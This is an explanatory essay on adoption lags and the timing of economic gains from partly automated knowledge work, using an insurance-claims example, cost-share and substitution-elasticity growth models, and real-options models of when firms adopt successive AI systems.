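# Adoption Lags and the Timing of Economic Gains from Partly Automated Knowledge Work

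## What partial automation and adoption lags are

Partial automation means that machines do some of the tasks in a job or process while people do the rest. For example, software reads the figures off an invoice and an accountant checks them, or an AI system drafts a contract and a lawyer edits it. An adoption lag is the time between when a technology can first do a task profitably and when it is widely used for that task. Such lags existed long before AI, and they can last long enough that a useful technology barely shows up in national statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity across the economy was still small.

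The first question is how large the gains are from automating part of the work when people must still do the rest. The second is whether adoption delays spread those gains over many years or produce a sudden jump after a period of little change. Some people expect a jump because they think most of the value will come only when a firm can take on an AI agent much as it takes on a new employee.

The adoption lag concerns the many parts of office jobs that AI can already do, though it still falls short on whole jobs. In late 2026, AI agents, meaning AI models that operate a computer through many steps on their own, can fill in forms, update customer records and write software. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that the best agents can finish software tasks that take a person about a work week. Agents are weaker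 where work calls for judgment or knowledge of a particular workplace. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks, none met the standard it sets for employees.

### Jobs, tasks and workflows

When a driver reports a collision that dented their car, an insurance clerk enters the details and asks for any missing photographs, a handler checks that the policy covers the damage, an adjuster decides who was at fault and how much to pay, and someone writes to the driver and sends the money. Each step is a task, and the whole chain from report to payment is a workflow. A job is the set of tasks that one person does, and it seldom matches a single workflow. The handler, for example, also deals with burglaries, trains a new colleague and talks to upset customers.

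Software can therefore take over a task without eliminating any jobs, and estimates that count jobs differ greatly from estimates that count tasks. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* cites a 2023 estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, but at least half the tasks of only about 19%.

The claims handler does knowledge work, which is work whose main inputs and outputs are information. Analysis, writing, programming and administration all count. Much of it is also remote work, meaning that people can do it entirely through a computer and an internet connection. An adjuster who walks through a flooded kitchen to estimate the damage does knowledge work that is not remote.

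AI matters well beyond insurance because it looks like a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Carollo and colleagues say that such a technology spreads widely, leads to further inventions that build on it, and keeps improving itself, and they judge that AI meets all three criteria. The continued improvement complicates timing, since a firm that buys an AI system today can be fairly sure that a better one is coming.

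### Five dates for one claim

Suppose an insurer wants AI to handle claims intake, which involves reading the driver's report, entering the details and asking for any missing information. Five events lie between the technology and the economic gain. The years below are invented to show how far apart these events can be.

| Date | What happens | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system can do claim intake well enough to be useful | 0 |
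| Profitability | The insurer would save more than it spends | 1 |
| First use | One team puts its first real claims through the system | 2 |
| Majority use | More than half of the insurer's claims pass through it | 5 |
| Measured productivity | Output per hour in insurance rises in national statistics | 7 |

The date when AI becomes capable of a kind of work depends heavily on how capability is measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent should succeed half the time. That rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems,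 and it likens the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore cannot necessarily do what an experienced claims handler does in a day.

Time horizons are much shorter when measured on work inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% reliability the horizons implied by METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His ratios depend on a conversion from a different index of AI capability, so the exact multiples are uncertain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original METR trend as task length doubling every four months. At that rate, a factor of 33 would delay the capability date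 by about five doublings, or some 20 months, and by longer if Naam is right that progress on real work is slower.

AI also becomes capable of knowledge work one task at a time. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI output by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. The best models met 65% of the criteria, and the graders would have sent all of the output back for revision. But the group had to drop one simple charting task from the test because a model could now produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work.

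A firm can save labor with a system that often makes mistakes, provided that workers can spot them quickly. Suppose a clerk takes 12 minutes to do the intake for a claim. With AI doing the first pass, she checks each result in 3 minutes and redoes from scratch the one in four that are too poor to use. Her average time per claim falls to 3 + 0.25 × 12 = 6 minutes, half of what it was.

Whether the system saves money depends on how many claims the insurer handles. If the clerk costs $40 an hour, the 6 minutes saved on each claim are worth $4. Running the system costs $1 a claim, so the insurer saves $3. It must also pay the integration cost, which is what a firm spends to make a technology useful, on data, training, controls, redesigned workflows and connections to its other software. If that cost is $180,000 and the system lasts three years, the insurer breaks even at 20,000 claims a year.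 A small insurer with 5,000 claims a year would lose money on the system, even though it can buy the same one on the same day. If insurers expect a better system to replace this one after one year, the break-even point triples to 60,000 claims.

The Brookings article applies the same logic to computer vision, software that interprets images. A bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of their effort checking the quality of ingredients, could save at most around $14,000 a year by automating the checks, far less than a suitable system would cost. Across the American economy, only 23% of the pay for such visual work went to tasks worth automating. That share could reach 88% if vendors sold one system to a whole industry, spreading the cost. These estimates use 2022 wages and assume costly customization for each use, so they are too dated to serve as a forecast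 for today's agents, but there is still a gap between what is feasible to automate and what is profitable to automate.

First use occurs when one team processes real claims with the system. It can come before the system is profitable, because firms run trials at a loss to learn from them. To reach majority use, the insurer also has to decide which claims still go to a person, retrain its staff and rearrange the steps that follow intake, since a clerk who finishes twice as fast otherwise just adds to the adjuster's backlog. Economists call this spending on organization, skills and processes complementary investment, and a new technology yields little without it.

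The last date depends on what statisticians measure. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labor and capital combined, and a standard equation connects the two:

growth of labor productivity = growth of total factor productivity + α × growth of capital per hour worked

Here α is capital's share of income, often about one third. If firms install 3% more equipment per hour worked and nothing else changes, labor productivity rises by about 1% and total factor productivity stays the same. A boom in computer purchases can therefore raise output per hour before anyone has learned to use the computers better.

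For the insurer, suppose that a claim takes 60 minutes of staff time and that AI saves 6 of them. When the first team puts 5% of claims through the system, the average falls to 59.7 minutes and claims handled per hour rise by 0.5%, which is too little to notice. At 60% of claims, the rise is 6.4%. Even this larger gain appears in productivity statistics only if the insurer cuts hours or sells more insurance with the same staff. If the handlers spend the saved time on friendlier telephone calls, customers may be better off while measured productivity does not change. Firms may also be putting hours into new processes that statisticians do not count as output, which is part of a pattern called the productivity J-curve.

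### First use and intensity of use

People confuse first use with majority use more often than any other pair of the five events. A firm where three analysts have tried a chatbot and a firm that sends most of its claims through an AI system both answer yes to a survey question about whether they use AI. The two firms differ in intensity of use, which is how much of a firm's work passes through the technology.

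Researchers found similar lags with older technologies. Fichman and Kemerer (1999) described information technologies that many firms acquired but few deployed widely, and they called the widening gap between acquisition and deployment an assimilation gap. Battisti and Stoneman (2003), in *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, studied computer-controlled machine tools in British metalworking and engineering. Use within firms tended to lag behind the spread from firm to firm. Many years after the tools were first used, most firms could own some while only a small share of the industry's output was made with them.

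That spread usually follows an S-shaped curve: slow at first, steep in the middle, flat towards the end. Its simplest form is the logistic curve,

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where F(t) is the share of firms that have adopted by year t, m is the year in which half of them have, and k sets the steepness. One explanation is imitation. Firms learn from existing users, so adoption runs fastest when users and non-users are both plentiful. Another looks to differences between firms. If most insurers are of middling size, a steadily falling price will bring in a few giants first, then the large middle within a short time, then the stragglers.

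Use within firms can follow its own curve. Suppose k is 0.5 for both curves, half of all insurers adopt by year 5, and the average adopter sends half its claims through the system by year 10. In year 5, adopters send about 7.6% of their claims through it, so the technology handles under 4% of the industry's claims even though half of insurers have adopted it. By year 10, it handles 46%. Someone who counts firms will therefore date the change about five years earlier than someone who counts claims.

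Records of actual AI use show the same distinction. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied the accounts of organizations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of the chatbot for large employers. The volume of text it generated for them grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that had already adopted it by June 2025, the volume grew nearly fourfold. If the starting volume is 1, these early adopters account for roughly 3 of the 6 units of growth, so a simple count of adopters would miss about half the expansion. Volume of text is only a rough guide to intensity, since a long answer counts the same whether or not anyone uses it.

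### Why published lags disagree

Fichman and Kemerer pointed out, in a passage that Swanson later quoted, that any two events in the process can define a gap. With the invented years in the table, a software vendor who counts from capability to first use would report a lag of two years for the insurer. For the same insurer, someone who counts from profitability to majority use, the closest match to the definition of an adoption lag given above, would report four years, and an economist who waits for the productivity statistics would report seven.

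Real sources also measure adoption lags between different points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says AI coding assistants were widely adopted one to four years after their release. For medical systems it gives three to five additional years, but it counts from when a system matches human accuracy in research and includes the time needed for regulatory approval and physician training. The two figures have different starting points, so subtracting one from the other would not give the extra delay in medicine. Economists who compare countries often measure only to a much earlier point. As Stokey (2018) notes, Comin and Hobijn dated the first arrival of major technologies in 166 countries, and a technology can arrive in a country years before many people there use it.

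Even figures presented as measures of use can differ widely. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) compares an official figure of 20% of EU enterprises using AI in 2025 with a survey in which 88% of organizations reported using it. The paper attributes the gap to layers of adoption, since surveys include experiments that official statistics leave out. Part of the gap could also come from differences in which organizations answered.

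The choice of dates matters for predicting whether the gains will come gradually or in a jump. If insurers try AI early but take years to extend it from one team to the next, first use will rise quickly while output per hour rises slowly. If they wait for a system that needs little integration and then put most of their claims through it at once, first use and majority use will come at almost the same time, and output per hour could rise sharply soon after.

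## Models of what automating part of office work is worth

In the example above, an insurer saves $3 on every claim once AI does the first pass at intake. Economists who add up such savings across all office work estimate that output would rise by anywhere from under 1% to more than tenfold. Much of the spread comes from differences in how much of the work AI takes over and how well a large supply of that work can make up for a shortage of everything else.

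### The cost-share rule

If claims intake makes up 10% of an insurer's costs and AI makes intake 30% cheaper, total costs fall by 3%. Similarly, the productivity gain for a whole economy is roughly the share of costs that AI affects times the proportional saving on those costs.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied this rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). To estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years, he multiplied four numbers, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists beside those of other economists:

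0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Tasks that AI could help with account for 20% of GDP. Firms find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks, so AI changes work worth 4.6% of GDP. It cuts the labor cost of that work by 27%. Labor accounts for 53.5% of the value added, so the overall gain is 0.66%, or about 0.07% a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got a gain ten times as large. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's 0.66% grows as their inputs replace his, one after another.

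| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labor's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The models differ mostly in how much work AI reaches and only a little in how much it saves on that work. Acemoglu's 23% is the computer vision estimate described earlier, which assumed that firms need costly customized systems. A chatbot subscription costs an office much less, so 23% is probably too low for knowledge work. The estimated savings, however, could be too high. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a review of research on AI and growth, notes that the evidence on cost savings comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI. Firms will find it harder to apply AI to complex work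 that depends on context.

The multiplication gives the size of the gain, but economists have to specify the ten-year period themselves. Any adoption lag is implicit in the second input. If half of the exposed tasks are worth automating but firms automate only half of those within the decade, the second input should be 25%, and the formula returns half the gain it would with full adoption. The result therefore excludes the part of AI's value that comes after the decade. Korinek and colleagues, who use a similar formula for growth scenarios to 2030, call the comparable input a "diffusion share," which makes the role of adoption clearer.

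The rule is also reliable only for fairly small changes. After the first 30% saving, intake makes up about 7% of the insurer's costs, so another 30% saving lowers total costs by only 2.2%. But the insurer might use much more intake once it is cheap, for example by accepting small claims that used to cost too much to process. To value a large change, economists need to know how much firms and customers will shift towards whatever has become cheap.

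### Elasticity of substitution and bottleneck tasks

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, and an input that becomes abundant takes a shrinking share of spending. If σ is above 1, spending shifts towards the abundant input. Matthew Barnett gives a historical example of each case in his 2025 analysis of remote work for Epoch AI. American farming became far more productive but shrank to 1–2% of GDP, because people with plenty of food spend their extra money on other things. British textile making also became far more productive during the Industrial Revolution, but it grew into a key part of the economy.

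Barnett's analysis uses a standard production function, which is a formula for how much an economy makes from given inputs:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1−α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of all other work, and A is general productivity. If A, R and N all start at 1, output also starts at 1, and α is remote work's share of costs. Barnett sets α at 0.34. The table shows how output changes when AI multiplies R while N stays the same.

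| Remote work multiplied by | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.44 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 1.19 | 1.51 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 1.51 | 303 |
| No limit | 1.19 | 1.52 | No limit |

The column for σ = 0.5 is easy to check by hand, because ρ is then −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). With N fixed at 1, doubling R from 1 to 2 gives 1/(0.17 + 0.66) = 1.20. Output can't exceed 1/0.66 = 1.52 however large R grows, because the 0.66 term remains. The work represented by that term includes the bottleneck tasks, which are still done slowly and limit output however fast the other tasks become. For example, if an insurer approves a kitchen repair in four seconds but the plumber is busy until March, the faster approval doesn't get the kitchen repaired any sooner.

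With σ at 10, people find ways to do without the plumber. They might fix the pipe themselves with step-by-step help from an AI system, or spend their money on something that doesn't require a plumber.

The value of σ therefore affects when the gains arrive as well as how large they are. Suppose AI doubles the amount of remote work every year. With low substitutability (σ = 0.5), output grows by 20% in the first year, 11% in the second and 6% in the third. Most of the gain comes early, and the total is capped. With high substitutability (σ = 10), output grows by 33%, then 48%, then 63%, so most of the gain comes later.

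The first row of the table suggests that σ is hard to estimate from early data. A 10% increase in remote work raises output by 3.2% at σ = 0.5 and by 3.4% at σ = 10, both close to the 3.4% given by the cost-share rule (34% of 10%). It is therefore hard to tell from national output in the first years of AI use whether an economy will soon reach a ceiling or is about to take off.

### Barnett's estimate for remote work

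Barnett had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model classified about 34% of tasks as doable entirely through a computer, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group. Even if AI took over all of these tasks, most people would still have part of their job left.

The formula requires a share of pay, though, rather than a count of tasks. Barnett cites an older study by Dingel and Neiman, who found that people could do 37% of American jobs from home and that those jobs accounted for 46% of wages. Setting α to 0.46 raises the ceiling at σ = 0.5 from 1.52 to 1.85.

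To model full automation, Barnett supposes that AI multiplies remote work by 100 to 1,000, which might mean tens of billions of digital workers in data centers. He finds that American output would then about double at σ = 0.5 and grow more than tenfold at σ = 10. If this took ten years, growth would average about 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% in the second.

The doubling requires people to change jobs, since the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is only 1.52 with AI alone. Barnett assumes that half the displaced remote workers, or 17% of all workers, move to other work. Added to the 66% already there, they raise N to 0.83/0.66 = 1.26 and the ceiling to 1.26/0.66, or about 1.9. More than two fifths of the total gain then depends on former office workers becoming, say, nurses or electricians, which could take years longer than installing the software. At σ = 10 the same move makes almost no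 difference.

Barnett thinks a high σ is much more likely, mainly because of what happened when about a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020. He reasons that output should have collapsed if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. GDP fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and he attributes much of that to people who stopped working altogether. When he fits the production function to American data since 2008, he gets a σ of 12.9, though he warns that the estimate isn't robust.

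He also looks at how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other, as a stand-in for remote and non-remote work. A review of 682 published estimates found that most lay between 1 and 3, or perhaps nearer 4 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish low ones. His pessimistic case of 0.5 comes from estimates of how readily people swap food for other goods.

The pandemic is weak evidence for such a large claim. The tasks that moved online were those best suited to it, while bricklayers and most nurses kept going to work. Governments also held up spending by paying out enormous sums. And Barnett wants to value a hundredfold increase in the amount of remote work, whereas the lockdowns mostly changed where people worked.

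Barnett also acknowledges that output may have held up because many office tasks had never needed an office. He argues that this would not change his conclusion, since AI could then take over even more work. But it would imply a high α and provide little evidence about σ. With α at 0.6 and σ at 0.5, output could rise to at most 2.5 times its starting level, with much of the gain coming early. That would be an enormous change, but much smaller than tenfold growth in which most of the gain comes late.

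A single σ for the whole economy can also hide bottlenecks within industries. For example, an invented economy has 100 hours of remote work and 100 hours of in-person work. It produces insurance policies, which each take three remote hours and one in-person hour, and house repairs, which each take one remote hour and three in-person hours. Neither industry can change these requirements, but customers treat one policy and one repair as interchangeable.

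At first the economy makes 25 policies and 25 repairs. If AI doubles the remote hours, it can make 62.5 policies and 12.5 repairs, or 75 in all. If AI triples them, it makes 100 policies and no repairs. Over this range, an extra remote hour adds as much as an extra in-person hour, so an economist would conclude that the two are perfect substitutes. After that, every in-person hour already goes into policies, so more remote hours add nothing.

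Real industries are more flexible than these two. Still, a σ measured over the modest shift of 2020 is weak evidence of what would happen if remote work grew a hundredfold.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti start from the opposite assumption about σ. They treat production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits the whole. People or machines can do each task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Across tasks, however, σ is well below 1, so plenty of one task cannot make up for too little of another.

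Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 and s = 0.34, this gives 1.52, the same ceiling as Barnett's formula. The two sides largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about σ. In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and assumed that all the work an AI could do in place of a remote worker makes up one third of GDP. The formula then gives 1.19, a gain of about 19% (the draft has 18%). Making software development, which is 2% of GDP, infinitely productive would add less than 1%.

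Their case for a low σ rests partly on studies of how easily capital replaces labor. One review put the average estimate at 0.3, and two other recent papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. They also point out that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Food's share also fell as food became abundant. The record of computers seems a better guide to office AI than the pandemic does, because it covers decades and a vast increase in supply. But earlier computers could do only narrow tasks, and an AI system that can do more kinds of work might be easier to substitute.

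The newest versions of the paper appear to use a lower, more pessimistic σ. The blog Bayesian Investor reported a σ of 0.2 in July 2026. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites an example from the working paper released in November in which a tenfold improvement in tasks worth 1% of GDP raises output by less than 1%, while a tenfold deterioration in the same tasks immediately cuts output by 68%. A σ of 0.2 gives that 68% loss and a gain of only 0.25%. With this σ, infinitely productive AI for all cognitive work would add 11% to GDP.

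Low substitutability does not always bring the gains early. It does so when machines get better and better at the same tasks. When they spread to more tasks, most of the gain comes near the end, as the formula shows:

| Share of GDP with infinitely productive machines | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| One half | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 80% | 1.99 | 1.50 |
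| 95% | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 3.2 |

At σ = 0.3, automating the first half of the economy adds 35% to output, while going from 95% to 99% automated doubles output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) likewise concludes that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, which delays the large gains. The table leaves out any gain from displaced people moving to the remaining tasks, so the early rows are probably too low.

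### What history adds to the model

To put dates on this process, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks in the past. No statistics on this exist, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing. At that pace, it takes about 40 years to automate half of what is left.

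Jones and Tonetti also found that switching a task to a machine brings no immediate gain if firms switch as soon as the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people mostly don't. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. If a machine and a clerk can both process a claim for $8 today and the machine's cost falls by 3.6% a year, then in ten years the machine will do it for about $5.60.

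Adoption lags change this result. The insurer in the earlier example switched only when AI and a clerk together could do intake for $5, not when AI could do it for $8, so it immediately saved $3 per claim. Firms that wait past the break-even point give up savings in the meantime, and their savings then jump when they adopt.

By the same estimates, the economy would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 if automation had stopped in 1950. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point advantage of machines shrinks to 0.1, and little remains of the effect that drives the projections. The authors say they plan to refine these measurements.

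In Jones and Tonetti's projections, new ideas speed up automation, and automation speeds up the search for ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, the gains are small for decades. In Jones's May 2026 slides, income per person in this scenario is 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 15% above it in 2060. The 2060 figure was 19% in the pair's January draft and 13% in their March draft, so the revisions have not changed the overall result much.

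The other projection assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then reaches 7.3% a year by 2030 and 13% by 2040, when income is about three times what the old trend would have given. Growth was somewhat slower in the March draft, but income still became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Both drafts and slides start the simulation in 2020, and the economy here grows at more than 4% a year from the start. The actual economy did not do that, so the dates in this projection are best read as the number of years after such a change begins.

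### Would general AI leave a fixed list of slow tasks?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously economists take weak links. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks that people have always had to do in some form. Given such a list, the historical record suggests a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate, such as running a kindergarten classroom or rewiring an old building.

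Bayesian Investor objects that this history comes from single-purpose machines. Engineers had to build a combine harvester for threshing and a different machine for painting cars. AI systems now learn skills that carry over from one task to another, so they might take over many of the remaining tasks within a few years of each other. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a change. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work by around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Some limits, such as energy, would remain, but σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter much.

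Formal models can support either side. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes work by Davidson and colleagues (2026) in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

The objection is convincing about office work, because a rate of automation averaged over 70 years of specialized machines is a poor guide to a technology that can learn most office tasks. It is much less convincing about robots. The author relies on the growing length of the tasks that AI agents can complete in METR's tests, which are mostly self-contained software problems. Progress on those does not show that a robot will soon be able to calm a confused patient at night.

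A fixed list can also be wrong in the other direction, because partial automation creates new work. The claims clerk who used to type in details now spends three minutes checking each result. If AI produces drafts faster than people can review them, reviewing becomes the bottleneck.

The dispute over robots matters less for office work alone. If AI took over all cognitive work within three years and robots did not improve, output would rise by 11% to 19% with σ between 0.2 and 0.3. That would add roughly 3.5 to 6 percentage points to annual growth for three years. Growth would then fall back until machines could do the physical work too.

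## Models of why firms wait to adopt

A firm can come out ahead by waiting to adopt a profitable AI system, even though it gives up savings every month, if a much better system is a year away and switching would waste most of what it would have spent on the current one. The economist Nathan Rosenberg made this argument in a 1976 essay, reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983). He thought that economists had neglected how much expected improvements affect the decision to adopt. If those expectations are ignored, a manager who turns down a machine that would pay for itself can look irrational even when the refusal makes sense.

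Faster progress can slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that when equipment suppliers innovate faster, buyers expect to lose more to obsolescence on whatever they buy first. This problem is acute for office AI because many of today's products are useful for only part of a job, and buyers expect something better soon.

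### A five-year example

Suppose an insurer plans five years ahead and, for simplicity, values a dollar in the fifth year as much as a dollar today. An AI system it can buy now would earn it $1 million a year. A successor will arrive in one year and earn $3 million a year. Each system costs $2 million to integrate.

| Plan | Earnings over five years | Integration cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, then adopt the successor | $12m | $2m | $10m |
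| Adopt now, replace after a year | $13m | $4m | $9m |
| Adopt now, never replace | $5m | $2m | $3m |

Today's system would return $5 million on a $2 million outlay. The insurer still does best not to adopt it, because the system would earn only $1 million before the successor replaced it.

Some of the integration work for the first system might be reusable with its successor, since cleaned-up data, written procedures and tests of output quality are useful whichever AI model the insurer runs. If half of the first $2 million of work can be reused, the successor costs only $1 million to integrate, and adopting now yields $10 million, the same as waiting. If more than half can be reused, adopting now is better.

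For a firm that will switch to the successor in any case, the comparison comes down to one line:

gain from adopting now = e × T − C + s

Here e is what today's system earns in a year, T is the number of years until the successor arrives, C is the cost of integrating today's system, and s is how much that work reduces the cost of integrating the successor. In the example, the gain is 1 × 1 − 2 + 0, a loss of $1 million. The successor's earnings cancel out because the insurer collects them from the second year under either plan. If the successor were two years away, the two plans would tie even if no integration work were reused, and if it were three years away, adopting now would be ahead by $1 million. A manager therefore needs to know when the successor will come and how much of the first integration will carry over. The successor's quality matters much less, as long as it is good enough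 to justify switching.

The successor might also be much easier to integrate. Suppose it is a drop-in remote worker, an AI agent that a firm could take on like a new employee, and integrating it costs only $0.2 million. Waiting then yields $11.8 million, while adopting now and replacing yields $10.8 million. Reuse could save at most $0.2 million, which is less than the $1 million difference. For adopting now to match waiting, today's system would have to earn at least $1.8 million in its single year of use, and it earns only $1 million.

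Even if systems improve steadily, an insurer stops waiting once the current system can repay its integration cost before the next one replaces it. Suppose each year's system earns $2 million a year more than the last and costs the same to integrate. The second year's system earns $3 million in twelve months and costs $2 million to integrate, so the insurer gains even if it then discards the system. Insurers with more claims will stop waiting earlier.

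### Uncertain successors

The insurer in the example knows exactly when the successor will arrive. *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) models a firm that knows what the current technology is worth but not when a better version will appear. The firm does best to upgrade once its equipment has fallen far enough behind the best available. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of such models, notes as a consequence that the mere announcement of a discovery can lead firms to put off buying what is already on sale.

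Suppose the successor to today's system either arrives next year or never does. If it never arrives, an insurer that waits adopts today's system a year late and makes $2 million, while one that adopts now makes $3 million. If the successor arrives with probability p, waiting is worth 2 + 8p and adopting now is worth 3 + 6p, in millions of dollars. The two are equal when p is one half. Two similar insurers can therefore make opposite choices because their managers interpret the same AI news differently. An insurer that gives the successor a 40% chance of arriving should adopt now, and one that gives it a 60% chance should wait.

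Waiting can be valuable even when no successor is coming, if the benefits of the investment are uncertain and the firm can't recover its cost. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, open with the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. A government can postpone the canal and still build it later, but it can't restore the swamp after building it. Similarly, an insurer that spends $2 million on integration can't get the money back. Suppose the expected benefits are $2 million today, and in a year the insurer will learn whether they are really $3 million or $1 million, with equal chances. Investing now gains nothing on average. If the insurer waits, it invests only if the benefits are $3 million, so it gains $1 million half the time, or $0.5 million on average. That $0.5 million is the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by learning more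 before it spends money it can't recover.

McDonald and Siegel worked out how large the benefits must be before a firm should stop waiting. In their simplest case, the firm can invest at any time, and the value of the benefits drifts up and down at random. It should invest when

benefits / cost = ε / (ε − 1), where ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = r

Here σ² is the variance of the yearly changes in the benefits, α is their expected growth rate, r is the interest rate, and ε is the positive solution of the second equation. If σ² is 0.02, which means typical swings of about 14% a year, r is 2%, and α is zero, then ε is 2, so the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), reached the same conclusion for reasonable values.

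The factor of two depends on the values assumed. With an interest rate of 6% and the other values unchanged, ε is 3 and the hurdle falls to 1.5 times the cost. If the interest rate is 2% and the benefits are expected to shrink by 5% a year, the hurdle is only about 1.2 times the cost.

Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998) combined the two lines of work in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*. In their model, a firm does not know when improvements will come or how large they will be, and it can't undo its choice. It should adopt later than the usual business rule suggests, which is to invest whenever future earnings, converted to today's money, exceed the cost. Farzin and colleagues also concluded, wrongly, that a firm able to switch several times should follow the usual rule for every switch but the last. Hoppe reports that Doraszelski later showed that the case for extra delay holds for any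 finite number of switches.

In *Investment in technological innovations*, Grenadier and Weiss (1997) modeled a series of innovations in which a firm that adopts the current one learns from it and so gains more from later ones. Their model produces four strategies, three of which appear in the five-year example: buying every generation ($9 million), skipping one and buying the next ($10 million), and buying one and keeping it ($3 million). The fourth is to wait for the new generation and then buy the old one. This would yield only $2 million in the example, but it can be sensible if the old system becomes much cheaper. In a preliminary paper, *Diffusion of new technology*, Götz and Åstebro (2006) found conditions under which some competing firms take up the new generation while others are still adopting the old one.

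### Do firms really wait for this reason?

Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested Rosenberg's idea on makers of printed circuit boards that were deciding whether to adopt surface-mount technology, which attaches components directly to the face of the board. Hoppe reports that uncertainty about future progress discouraged firms from adopting the version on sale, and that firms with more skill and knowledge were also less inclined to adopt early. This suggests some of the delay was deliberate, because ignorance would have held back the less skilled firms most.

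Hoppe's leading example of a long delay is the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking. Engineers developed it in 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. It accounted for 12% of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80% by 1980. Doraszelski attributes such lags to firms waiting until engineers had improved the new technology enough. But steelmakers also owned older furnaces that still worked, which could explain the delay too. The dates alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

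Rosenberg himself came to doubt that firms could calculate the right moment to adopt. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, he observed that an innovation's value depends on later improvements, complementary inventions and uses nobody has thought of yet. A manager who doesn't know how these unknowns are related may have no well-defined best strategy. The models are therefore better at showing which considerations favor delay than at predicting how long a particular insurer will wait.

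### Deploy, pilot or wait

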